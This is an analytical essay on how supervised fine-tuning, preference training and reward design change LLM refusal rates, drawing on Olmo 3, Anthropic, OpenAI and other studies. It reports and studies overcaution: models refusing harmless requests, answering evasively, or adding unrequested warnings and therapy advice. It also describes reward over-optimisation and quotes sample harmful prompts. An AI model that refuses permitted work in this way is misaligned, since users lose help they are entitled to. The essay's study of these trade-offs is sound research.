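The 48% average in *Base LLMs refuse too* comes from three base models, and the chat format was changed for two of them. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat version's format. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers altered the markers slightly and labelled the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA 1 7B, they removed the introductory text that its chat version normally receives, because that text describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have taught the base model how to behave.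 They gave each model 100 harmful instructions and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". They expected this method to miss some refusals, especially from base models, whose wording is less predictable.

Even the label "assistant" may affect how often a base model refuses. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that assistants in ordinary text often turn down harmful instructions, and another replied that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be less scrupulous. Adding an introduction that described a polite assistant raised Pythia 12B's refusal rate from 13% to 100%. If a chat version of Pythia refused 90%, tuning would appear to have raised the rate by 77 percentage points when compared with the base model without the introduction, but lowered it by 10 when compared with the base model with it.

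It is also unclear which models now count as base models. Commenters noted that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, and that the training data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the study, included synthetic text and examples of instruction following. The researchers accepted this as a limitation. LLaMA 1 7B is the clearest example of a base model among the three, since its web text predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version were long and moralising. When researchers shifted its internal activity towards refusal, it sometimes claimed not to understand the request. Counting refusals by their opening phrases does not distinguish between these kinds of response.

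The refusal rate of a base model therefore depends heavily on the model, the prompts and the format. Base models refuse some harmful requests and tuned models usually refuse many more, but the exact size of the increase is not very informative.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Comparing later training stages avoids most of this trouble, because the supervised and preference-tuned versions both use a chat format. The best models currently available for this are Olmo 3, an openly documented family with a published checkpoint for each stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The model has two branches that start from the same base, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first. Each branch goes through supervised fine-tuning, direct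 preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning (RL).

The researchers collected one answer to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public sets of harmful prompts. A Claude model judged the answers, marking one unsafe if it gave substantive help with the harmful request. For SORRY-Bench, the researchers also used the benchmark's own judge, which scores whether an answer fulfils the request. It marks answers as fulfilling the request much more often than the Claude model marks them unsafe.

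| Olmo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench: unsafe | AILuminate: unsafe | SORRY-Bench: fulfilled, by its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

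Supervised fine-tuning accounts for essentially all of the improvement. In the Instruct branch, it cut the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by 36 points. DPO then raised the rate by 2.3 points, and RL lowered it by 1.4. Anyone who compared only the base model with the finished one would see a fall of 35 points and might well attribute it to preference training, even though the preference stage, DPO, raised the unsafe rate.

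Latif and colleagues ran the supervised Instruct model twice at identical settings, and it scored 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. The final Instruct model's 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is therefore indistinguishable from the supervised model's score. The rise after DPO is harder to explain as variation between runs. It appears in both branches, on both sets of prompts and with both judges, and on AILuminate the Instruct branch gives about 50 more unsafe answers out of 1,200. The final Instruct model gives unsafe answers to AILuminate prompts about twice as often as the supervised one.

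The study does not establish why. One possibility is that most comparisons in the preference data rewarded fuller, more useful answers. Preference training multiplies the odds of whatever the data favours, so if the data favours thorough replies, the model will give them in place of some refusals.

Five other versions went straight from the base model to RL, without training on demonstrations. The version trained on instruction-following gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, the one trained on mathematics to 35.1%, and the one trained with a general objective to 55.7%, compared with 39.0% for the base model. According to SORRY-Bench's own judge, the general-objective version fulfilled 89% of the harmful requests. Reinforcement learning evidently does not inherently make a model refuse. However, the five versions differ in their data as well as their objectives, so the ranking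 cannot be attributed to the objectives alone.

The first step in each branch changed the prompt format as well as the weights, because the base model received plain text and every later version received its chat format. The format may therefore account for some of the 36-point difference. Subtracting the unsafe rate from 100% also doesn't give the refusal rate, because answers that ramble or miss the point count as safe. The base model avoided giving harmful help in 61% of its SORRY-Bench answers, but it may have refused less often than that.

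How a model is run can affect its safety as much as a training stage does. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off and on, without changing the weights. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, a larger change than DPO produced in either Olmo branch according to the same judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rise was only 1.7 points, close to what chance could produce. Randomness in word choice had less effect. The supervised Olmo model's unsafe rate stayed within about a point across ordinary settings and rose only when the researchers made its output very random.

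VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model that its makers built by further training the already released Qwen2.5-3B. On a smaller set of 200 harmful prompts, with eight answers to each, 12.3% of the original model's final answers were unsafe, compared with 16.6% of VibeThinker's. The difference is modest, but it is in the same direction as the gap between the Think and Instruct branches of Olmo. In both cases the training data also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause.

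### The other half of the score: harmless requests refused

Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal across the Olmo stages. This is a serious gap, because the supervised Instruct model's safety scores, the best in the table, might be high because it refuses too many harmless requests. In that case, DPO could have been correcting the model's excessive caution, with the extra unsafe answers as a side effect.

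Demonstrations alone can make a model refuse too many harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, with no preference stage. After training on refusals in the usual form, an apology followed by an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. But it fully answered only 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest-Safe, which uses alarming words innocently, and 41% in a similar set called OKTest. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it replied that it could not explain how to do anything that might cause harm or damage. Mistral-7B fully answered 49% of the questions in XSTest-Safe and 55% in OKTest.

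The experimenters then removed the apology from the 256 safety examples and kept the explanation. Llama now answered 71% of the XSTest-Safe questions and still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, one of the two harmful sets. When the explanations named the specific act and why it was wrong, Llama answered 80% of the XSTest-Safe questions, and its compliance with AdvBench requests rose to 4%. Mistral showed the same pattern, ultimately answering 83% of the harmless questions and complying with 6% of the harmful requests. An automated judge labeled the responses, counting partial refusals and excessive caution as failures to answer. Its labels on harmless questions agreed well with human labels.

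This is a large change to come from the wording of 256 examples. A model entering preference training may therefore refuse most questions containing the word "shoot" or answer most of them, even if it refuses nearly every plainly harmful request.

Measuring how the next stage changes both scores requires refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts at each checkpoint. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports these rates for five models, including the Arabic models ALLaM and Fanar. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

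| Model | Starting version | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 88.1 / 16.3 |
| Fanar | 74.7 / 28.8 | 90.0 / 14.0 | estimate only |
| Llama | 79.6 / 10.6 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 96.2 / 31.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 |

The starting versions already refused 70% to 86% of harmful prompts, far more than base models usually do, so they had probably had some safety training. If so, the table shows the effect of additional tuning.

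Each training stage can change how often a model refuses overall, which moves its refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts in the same direction. It can also make the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones, which widens the gap between the two rates. Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap in all five models, though only from 69 to 71 points for Llama, whose two refusal rates rose by nearly the same amount. DPO mostly changed how often the models refused overall. Llama refused more prompts of both kinds, and the two Qwen models refused fewer. The gap widened only for Qwen 7B, by two points, and narrowed for ALLaM, Llama and Qwen 3B.

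DPO raised Llama's refusal rate by 3 points on harmful prompts and by 9 points on benign ones. Judging only from the harmful prompts, we would say that DPO made Llama safer. Whether the change is worthwhile overall depends on how often each kind of request arrives, and for most products benign requests are vastly more common.

*Olmo 3* (2025) tests for over-refusal with the full XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that resemble them and gives credit for refusing the former and answering the latter. Four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Think model scored between 91.8 and 93.9 out of 100. This is reassuring about the larger model, because a model that refused most of the harmless questions could not score so high. But the score combines both kinds of success, so a version that had become more cautious could score the same as one that had become more permissive. It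 therefore cannot show how DPO changed the 7-billion-parameter model.

### The missing commercial base models

These stage-by-stage results come from small open models, but most people use large, closed ones. OpenAI published the GPT-4 base model's scores on TruthfulQA, calibration and exams, but it compared the finished model's refusals and answers on sensitive topics with those of earlier products, not the base model's. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change in GPT-4 came from demonstrations and how much came from RLHF.

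Outsiders can usually test only the finished version of a newer commercial model, and even that is hard to test in isolation. When Latif and colleagues sent harmful prompts to GPT-5.5, between 18% and 21% of the requests were blocked by the provider or got an empty reply. They counted these as safe under their scoring rules. Some of that measured safety may come from a filter outside the model, which preference training does not change.

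The open results are still a reason for caution in attributing commercial models' refusals to preference training. In Olmo 3, in the fine-tuning experiments on Llama and Mistral, and in Labunets's comparison of OLMo 2 checkpoints, demonstrations were enough to establish refusal. Preference training then adjusted the behaviour, sometimes towards refusal and sometimes away from it. The larger companies' models are probably not wholly different, but preference training may well change their refusals more than it changed Olmo's. These companies use far more preference data, with written rules and rewards aimed specifically at refusals, and Ganguli and colleagues' results suggest that RLHF has more effect on larger models.

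## Experiments that change what the reward favours

Preference training raises refusals in some models and lowers them in others, and comparing checkpoints doesn't explain why. A more direct approach is to change the instructions, rules or data behind the reward while keeping the training algorithm much the same. Several developers have done this, some only after a training run went wrong.

### Raters who picked the worse answer

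Bai and colleagues found early in their work that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help to any user who sounded at all unhappy.

They traced this to their harmlessness comparisons, in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers and then continued the conversation from it. If a worker asks for help with a bank robbery and picks a detailed plan over a vague one, the reward model learns to score the vague plan higher, but the worker's next message follows up on the detailed one. Beyond the first exchange, the data gave no guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The models could learn from it only what to avoid, and a reply like "I can't answer that" avoids all of it. Such a reply is also easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request.

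Two plots supported this explanation. The first showed the reward model's scores for answers in the comparison data, with helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separated. The second tracked its scores for the model's own answers to new prompts during training. On helpfulness prompts, the scores for the model's answers stayed within the ordinary range of the comparison data. On harmlessness prompts, they rose into the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples and its scores were less reliable. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

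More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because if a bare refusal counts as the least harmful reply, a model learns it quickly and then has little left to improve. The team wanted a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that future raters pick the best answer instead of the worst, although workers had found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply.

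So changing the mix of prompts was enough to reduce the excessive caution. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the evidence is score curves and the team's own description, with no count of how often the therapy advice appeared before and after.

### Two goals in one reward model

Bai and colleagues also tested whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict inside the reward model. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind scored far below chance, about 50%, on the other, so one trained only on helpfulness had in effect learned to score the more harmful answer higher. Mixing the data largely solved this, especially in big models. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters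 and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The same comparisons, which Anthropic published, are still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that people were downloading them more than 28,000 times a month in October 2026. Tanwar and Atanasova used the data to train 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then tested the models on pairs of responses, one of which was a refusal. The harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher 99% of the time when refusing was right, but scored the answer higher only 6% of the time when answering was right. Using such a model as the only reward would push an assistant towards refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous.

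The reward models trained on both goals often did worse than the specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, of the test items at least one specialist got right, the mixed model also got 62% right on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. These figures probably overstate the loss. If one specialist nearly always prefers refusing and the other tends to prefer answering, at least one of them will be right on most items, even if neither can tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

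Their evidence from inside the network is more convincing. Nearly half of the neurons they linked to the two goals were linked to both. When they copied these neurons' activity into the mixed model, activity from a helpful specialist and activity from a harmless specialist moved its scores in opposite directions. The two goals seem to rely on the same parts of a small network and interfere with each other there. The 2022 results suggest that this interference may be weaker in large reward models.

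### Rewarding explanations instead of evasions

Anthropic next tried to reduce evasiveness directly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message. They attributed this to raters rewarding evasive answers. Their new method replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI judgments based on 16 short written principles.

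In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered about 183,000 provocative prompts. The researchers then had it criticise and rewrite each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The revision says that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

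In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimated the probability that each was better according to a randomly chosen principle. A reward model was trained on these estimates and on human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning followed as before.

The resulting model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than models trained on human labels at the same level of helpfulness. However, the team had also changed the crowdworkers' instructions. If two answers were equally harmless, workers now had to prefer the one that explained its objection. The harmlessness scores of models trained on human labels then fell late in training, probably because the models were becoming more evasive. Under the earlier instructions, greater evasiveness might well have raised their scores. The two studies' harmlessness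 scores therefore measure somewhat different things. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of AI labels, because the new models also started from the revised answers.

Models trained for too long again showed over-optimisation, this time by becoming harsh or adding stock reassurance to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai, Kadavath and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and kept the AI judge's labels from being too certain. Both changes seemed to help, though the team judged this mostly by reading samples.

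### Rule-based rewards in GPT-4

For GPT-4, OpenAI kept human comparisons and added a second source of reward, a set of classifiers that the *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls rule-based reward models. Each classifier is GPT-4 with no extra training for the task. It receives a written rubric, the answer to be graded and, optionally, the user's prompt, then picks one option from a multiple-choice list. The options are roughly a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as a rambling one), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that does not refuse.

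The reward for refusing or answering depends on the prompt. If a user asks how many paracetamol tablets to put in a husband's dinner to kill him, the model earns extra reward for refusing. If OpenAI knows the question is safe and answerable, such as where to buy cheap cigarettes, the model earns extra reward for not refusing. Without the second kind of prompt, a model could earn all the extra reward by refusing everything.

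A rubric can also control style quite finely. A sample that OpenAI published has 18 options, lettered A to R. Option A covers only refusals that apologise and say the model can't help, without giving reasons or mentioning rules or safety. Refusals that give reasons fall under B. The classifier writes the letter before its explanation.

OpenAI did not report a comparison of GPT-4 with and without these rewards. It added demonstrations in weak areas at the same time, so the 82% fall in responses to disallowed requests can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

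### Rules against human ratings

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI ran the missing comparison with a later version of the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human ratings of answers to several thousand safety-related prompts, and the third used rules instead of human ratings for the same prompts. The prompts included boundary cases that the model should carry out, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

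The rules consist of yes-or-no statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology, that it judges the user or that it complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is usually one of the grader's probabilities, and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that the total ranked synthetic answers correctly. For a request that the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal had to score higher than one that scolds the user, and both had to score higher than an answer with disallowed content. The researchers needed human labels for only 518 answers, and used those labels to tune the grader's prompts.

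The table gives the results from human judges, and from an automated judge on unsafe prompts in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

| Safety training | Free of disallowed content (human judges) | Safe requests answered (human judges) | Free of disallowed content (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

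Training on human ratings made the model almost perfectly safe, but it then refused about 15% of safe requests. The model trained with the rules avoided most of those refusals but produced slightly more disallowed content. Which is preferable depends on the potential harm, since a safety gap of three or four points could be acceptable for crude jokes but not for weapons.

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two rates. The model trained with rules scores 97.1 and the one trained with human ratings scores 91.7. The model with no safety training scores 95.8, higher than the one trained with human ratings, even though it gave disallowed content in 31% of its WildChat answers. The human judges' test contained 283 requests that the model should answer and only 70 that it should refuse, and the first column appears to count answers to both.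 A model with no safety training can look fairly safe on this mix of requests, so the separate rates are more useful than the F1 score.

The other figures also depend on the judge and the prompts. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, passed 86% of the untrained model's WildChat answers instead of 69%, though it ranked the three models in the same order. The model with human ratings answered about 96% of 198 harmless questions from XSTest, so it over-refused much less there. The human judges were on the research team but did not know which model had written which answer.

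### A shortage of bad refusals

The model with human ratings in the table was a second attempt. The first one refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

Experienced annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. Their detailed guidelines called for varied answers but did not specify how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a needless refusal. Only about a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-rated answers. Across the whole dataset, refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

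Mu and colleagues then replaced one weak answer to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and trained again. The new model refused about 16% of the safe requests, while the earlier one had refused all of them. The algorithm, the annotators and the written policy had not changed. This is unusually clear evidence that refusals can depend on a small detail of the comparison data, although the team made the change to repair a failed run, not as a designed experiment.

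Raters also fill gaps in guidelines with their own assumptions. In one experiment, when people mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number. A model that learned this preference would give the same number to users in other countries, where it would be useless.

In a smaller model, the team varied the amount of safety data used in reinforcement learning with rules. With more safety prompts, the model became safer and refused slightly more safe requests, while the style of its refusals improved most. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer showed a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. For prompts about self-harm, the policy asked for an empathetic reply that acknowledged the user's feelings and declined to describe methods. The model did this badly at first, but improved when the team increased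 the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of safe prompts to roughly the same number. Its other safety scores did not get worse.

The amount of safety data is a poor guide to how a model will behave. Badly balanced safety data made one model refuse everything even at a 1% share, while a larger share of well-balanced prompts did little harm.

### The wording of refusals

Over-refusal depends on how the refusals in the safety demonstrations are worded, as well as on the number of demonstrations. In *Refuse without Refusal*, dropping the apology from the demonstrations reduced over-refusal, and further experiments help explain why.

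One experiment moved the apology from the start of each safety example to the end, which raised the share of XSTest-Safe questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 39% to 60%. In another, the researchers removed the apologies and began every safety example with "Thank you for asking!" The phrase is not a refusal, but the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions, compared with 71% when the examples had no fixed opening. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55%. The model seems to learn any repeated opening as a habit that alarming words can trigger.

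The researchers tested this by adding the apology only to examples that contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Apologies tied to other words left that figure at 88% or higher. The result for "money" is less clear. The model answered 60% of harmless questions containing "money" before the change and 36% when the apology was tied to that word, but the rate also fell to 42% when the apology was tied to any of the other words, a difference of three questions out of 50.

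These experiments used supervised fine-tuning alone, but preference training starts from the fine-tuned model and can amplify its habits.

### Safe completions

GPT-4's rules, like most safety training of the time, sorted prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI moved away from this in GPT-5 in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argued that a model trained to refuse relies too much on how a prompt sounds. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 worked out the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

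OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Whether the model should answer used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For instance, the model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but may not give instructions. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse politely even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

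Training begins with demonstrations of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ is safety, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

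Suppose a user asks which methods car thieves find most effective, and the model produces three answers. The scores here are invented for illustration.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for defeating the locks on a particular car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview of common methods and how to guard against them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

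A reward for correct refusals would give the second answer full marks if the judge classed the question as harmful. Here it receives only slightly more than the instructions, and training favours the overview. Multiplying the scores also prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation, because an answer with a safety score of zero receives no reward, however useful it is. If the reward were $h + s$, the instructions would receive 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, which is much too small a difference.

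The reward could favour a mild violation when a request has no safe answer that is very helpful. For example, an answer with helpfulness $h = 0.9$ and safety $s = 0.6$ would earn 0.54, while a courteous refusal with $h = 0.4$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.4. Whether this happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls for small violations.

### The matched pair

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. One learned to refuse in the older way, and the other learned safe completion. The two approaches differ in their demonstrations as well as their rewards, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reward formula.

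The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt four times. An automated judge marked answers as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers also sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request could serve either purpose.

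The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The scale explains part of the gain on malicious prompts. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model that replaces flat refusals with alternatives will score higher even if the user has no interest in the alternatives.

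The safe-completion model did slightly worse on safety than the refusal model in one case, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably less serious. They had a model grade how harmful the unsafe answers were, and a smaller proportion of the safe-completion model's unsafe answers fell into the moderate and high categories. But that proportion would also fall if the model had added some mild failures to the same number of serious ones. If the reward tolerates small violations in helpful answers, one might expect extra mild failures.

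Human ratings are more reassuring, because they cover all the answers and not just the failures. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They used their own judgment and did not see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's, and the share they found clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They judged the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's answer more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They also tended to prefer the safe-completion answer when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

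A separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk gave a similar result. The two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

The case for safe completion is therefore strongest on helpfulness. The improvement in safety was small overall and clearest for dual-use requests, where judging the user's intent is hardest.

### The comparison between o3 and GPT-5

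Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning model and found larger improvements in safety. The automated judge rated GPT-5 safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful 56% of the time and o3 more helpful 32% of the time. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

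These two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. A more capable model may be better at working out what a safe answer should contain. The matched pair showed no overall safety gain on malicious prompts, so most of GPT-5's 10-point advantage there may well have come from something other than the change in training method. But its lead in helpfulness was about the same size as the lead in the matched pair, so safe completion is a more plausible explanation for that part of the improvement.

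## Developers' comparisons of successive models, from GPT-4 to 2026

To report on refusals, developers usually run a new model and an older one on the same prompts and publish the change, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and o3. These comparisons matter because they cover large commercial models whose internals outsiders can't examine. But successive models differ in many ways, and the developer picks the prompts, writes the rules that define a good answer and scores the answers.

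According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

### The chart behind the two percentages

OpenAI published the 82% and 29% figures with a bar chart of what it calls the incorrect behaviour rate. The chart compares GPT-4 with two models of the GPT-3.5 generation, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, separately for sensitive and disallowed prompts. A second chart covers only the disallowed categories and shows how often OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated classifier for harmful text, flagged the models' answers. GPT-4 had much lower rates than its predecessors in both charts.

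OpenAI collected prompts designed to draw out content in categories of its content policy, such as hate speech and illicit advice, then used classifiers and human analysis to decide whether the answers contained it. The rates therefore describe how the models respond when someone is trying to get a bad answer. A week after the launch, Popular Science's *OpenAI’s newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories* left out that qualification. It reported the 82% figure as a general fall in the chance that the model would respond to disallowed requests, and contrasted it with stress tests in which the new model still produced misinformation. Those tests don't refute the figure, because many failures could remain after a fall of that size.

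OpenAI also used these tests to compare versions of the model during training, and focused them on areas where it was adding safety work. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the results weaker evidence. When a team keeps checking the same test while adjusting a model, the model tends to do better on that test than on new prompts of the same kind.

### Working back from the percentages

The report's text gives the two changes but not the underlying rates. An 82% fall could hypothetically mean that GPT-3.5 answered 10% of the hard disallowed prompts and GPT-4 answered 1.8%, or that the rates were 40% and 7.2%. If no bar in the chart rises above the top axis label, GPT-3.5 failed on at most 50% of the disallowed prompts and GPT-4 on at most 9%.

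The 29% is more ambiguous. Suppose, again for illustration, that GPT-3.5 handled 60% of sensitive prompts correctly:

| Reading of "29% more often" | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rise by 29% of their old share | 60% | 77% | 23% |
| Correct answers rise by 29 percentage points | 60% | 89% | 11% |
| Incorrect answers fall by 29% of their old share | 60% | 72% | 28% |

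All three readings fit the chart's axis, but the wording favours the first. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI writes "percentage points" when it means them, as in a 19-point gain on its internal tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's launch page describes what is evidently the same gain as scoring "40% higher", without saying that the figure is relative. Together, the two figures imply that GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%.

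If the first reading is right, GPT-3.5 was correct at most 77.5% of the time, because GPT-4 can't have been correct more than 100% of the time. If GPT-3.5's bar stays below the 50% label, it was correct at least half the time. The improvement is then between 14.5 and 22.5 percentage points, and GPT-4 may still have mishandled as many as 35% of the sensitive prompts. This is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably not guess that so many failures could remain.

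The toxicity claim is easier to interpret because OpenAI published both rates. Toxic continuations fell from about 65 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000, a relative reduction of 89%. Most of GPT-3.5's continuations were already harmless, so the absolute reduction was less than six percentage points.

### What OpenAI did not publish

Neither the report nor its system card, the document on safety testing that OpenAI attached to it, gives the number of prompts in the main safety test, a breakdown by topic or a margin of error. The number of prompts matters because one answer can noticeably change the result of a small test. If GPT-3.5 had failed on 11 of 100 prompts and GPT-4 on two, failures would have fallen by 82%, and one more failure by GPT-4 would have reduced the drop to 73%. If GPT-3.5 had failed on 110 of 1,000 prompts and GPT-4 on 20, one more failure by GPT-4 would have reduced the drop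 only to 81%.

The larger omission is a rate of over-refusal. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-4 against needless refusals, but its evidence of improvement is an example, the question about cheap cigarettes, rather than a measurement. A model that had become more reluctant to answer anything could also have achieved the 82%. The score for sensitive prompts might reveal this if OpenAI counted a needless refusal of a medical question as incorrect, but the report doesn't define "incorrect" precisely enough to tell.

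OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had designed and tested most of its safeguards and measurements in English and from a US-centric point of view. The figures are therefore a weak guide to how GPT-4 behaved in Hindi or Arabic.

### Two tuned models

The 82% figure compares two models that had both learned from human preferences. OpenAI says on the launch page that it tuned GPT-4 by "applying the same process we used with GPT-3.5". The figure would measure the effect of RLHF only if GPT-3.5 had been trained without RLHF and had otherwise been the same model as GPT-4.

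OpenAI changed many other things between the models. It trained a new, more capable base model and filtered the pretraining data to reduce the amount of erotic text. It hired more than 50 outside experts to attack the model and turned some of their findings into training data. It also collected rankings from people who were trying to get around the model's rules. To help GPT-4 learn the boundary between disallowed and allowed requests, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into near-identical allowed ones. It also added the rule-based rewards.

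Readers can't work out from the published figure how much each of these changes contributed. If the new base model alone halved the rate of disallowed answers, and the new safety training then removed 64% of what was left, the rate would fall to 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 of its old value, a drop of 82%. The drop would be the same if the base model raised the rate by half and the safety training then removed 88% of the result, since 1.5 × 0.12 is also 0.18.

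The second possibility is plausible. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, an early version of GPT-4 with few safety measures posed increased risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. Without safety training, a more capable model can give more harmful help. The 82% figure may well understate the effect of GPT-4's safety training, and it doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone.

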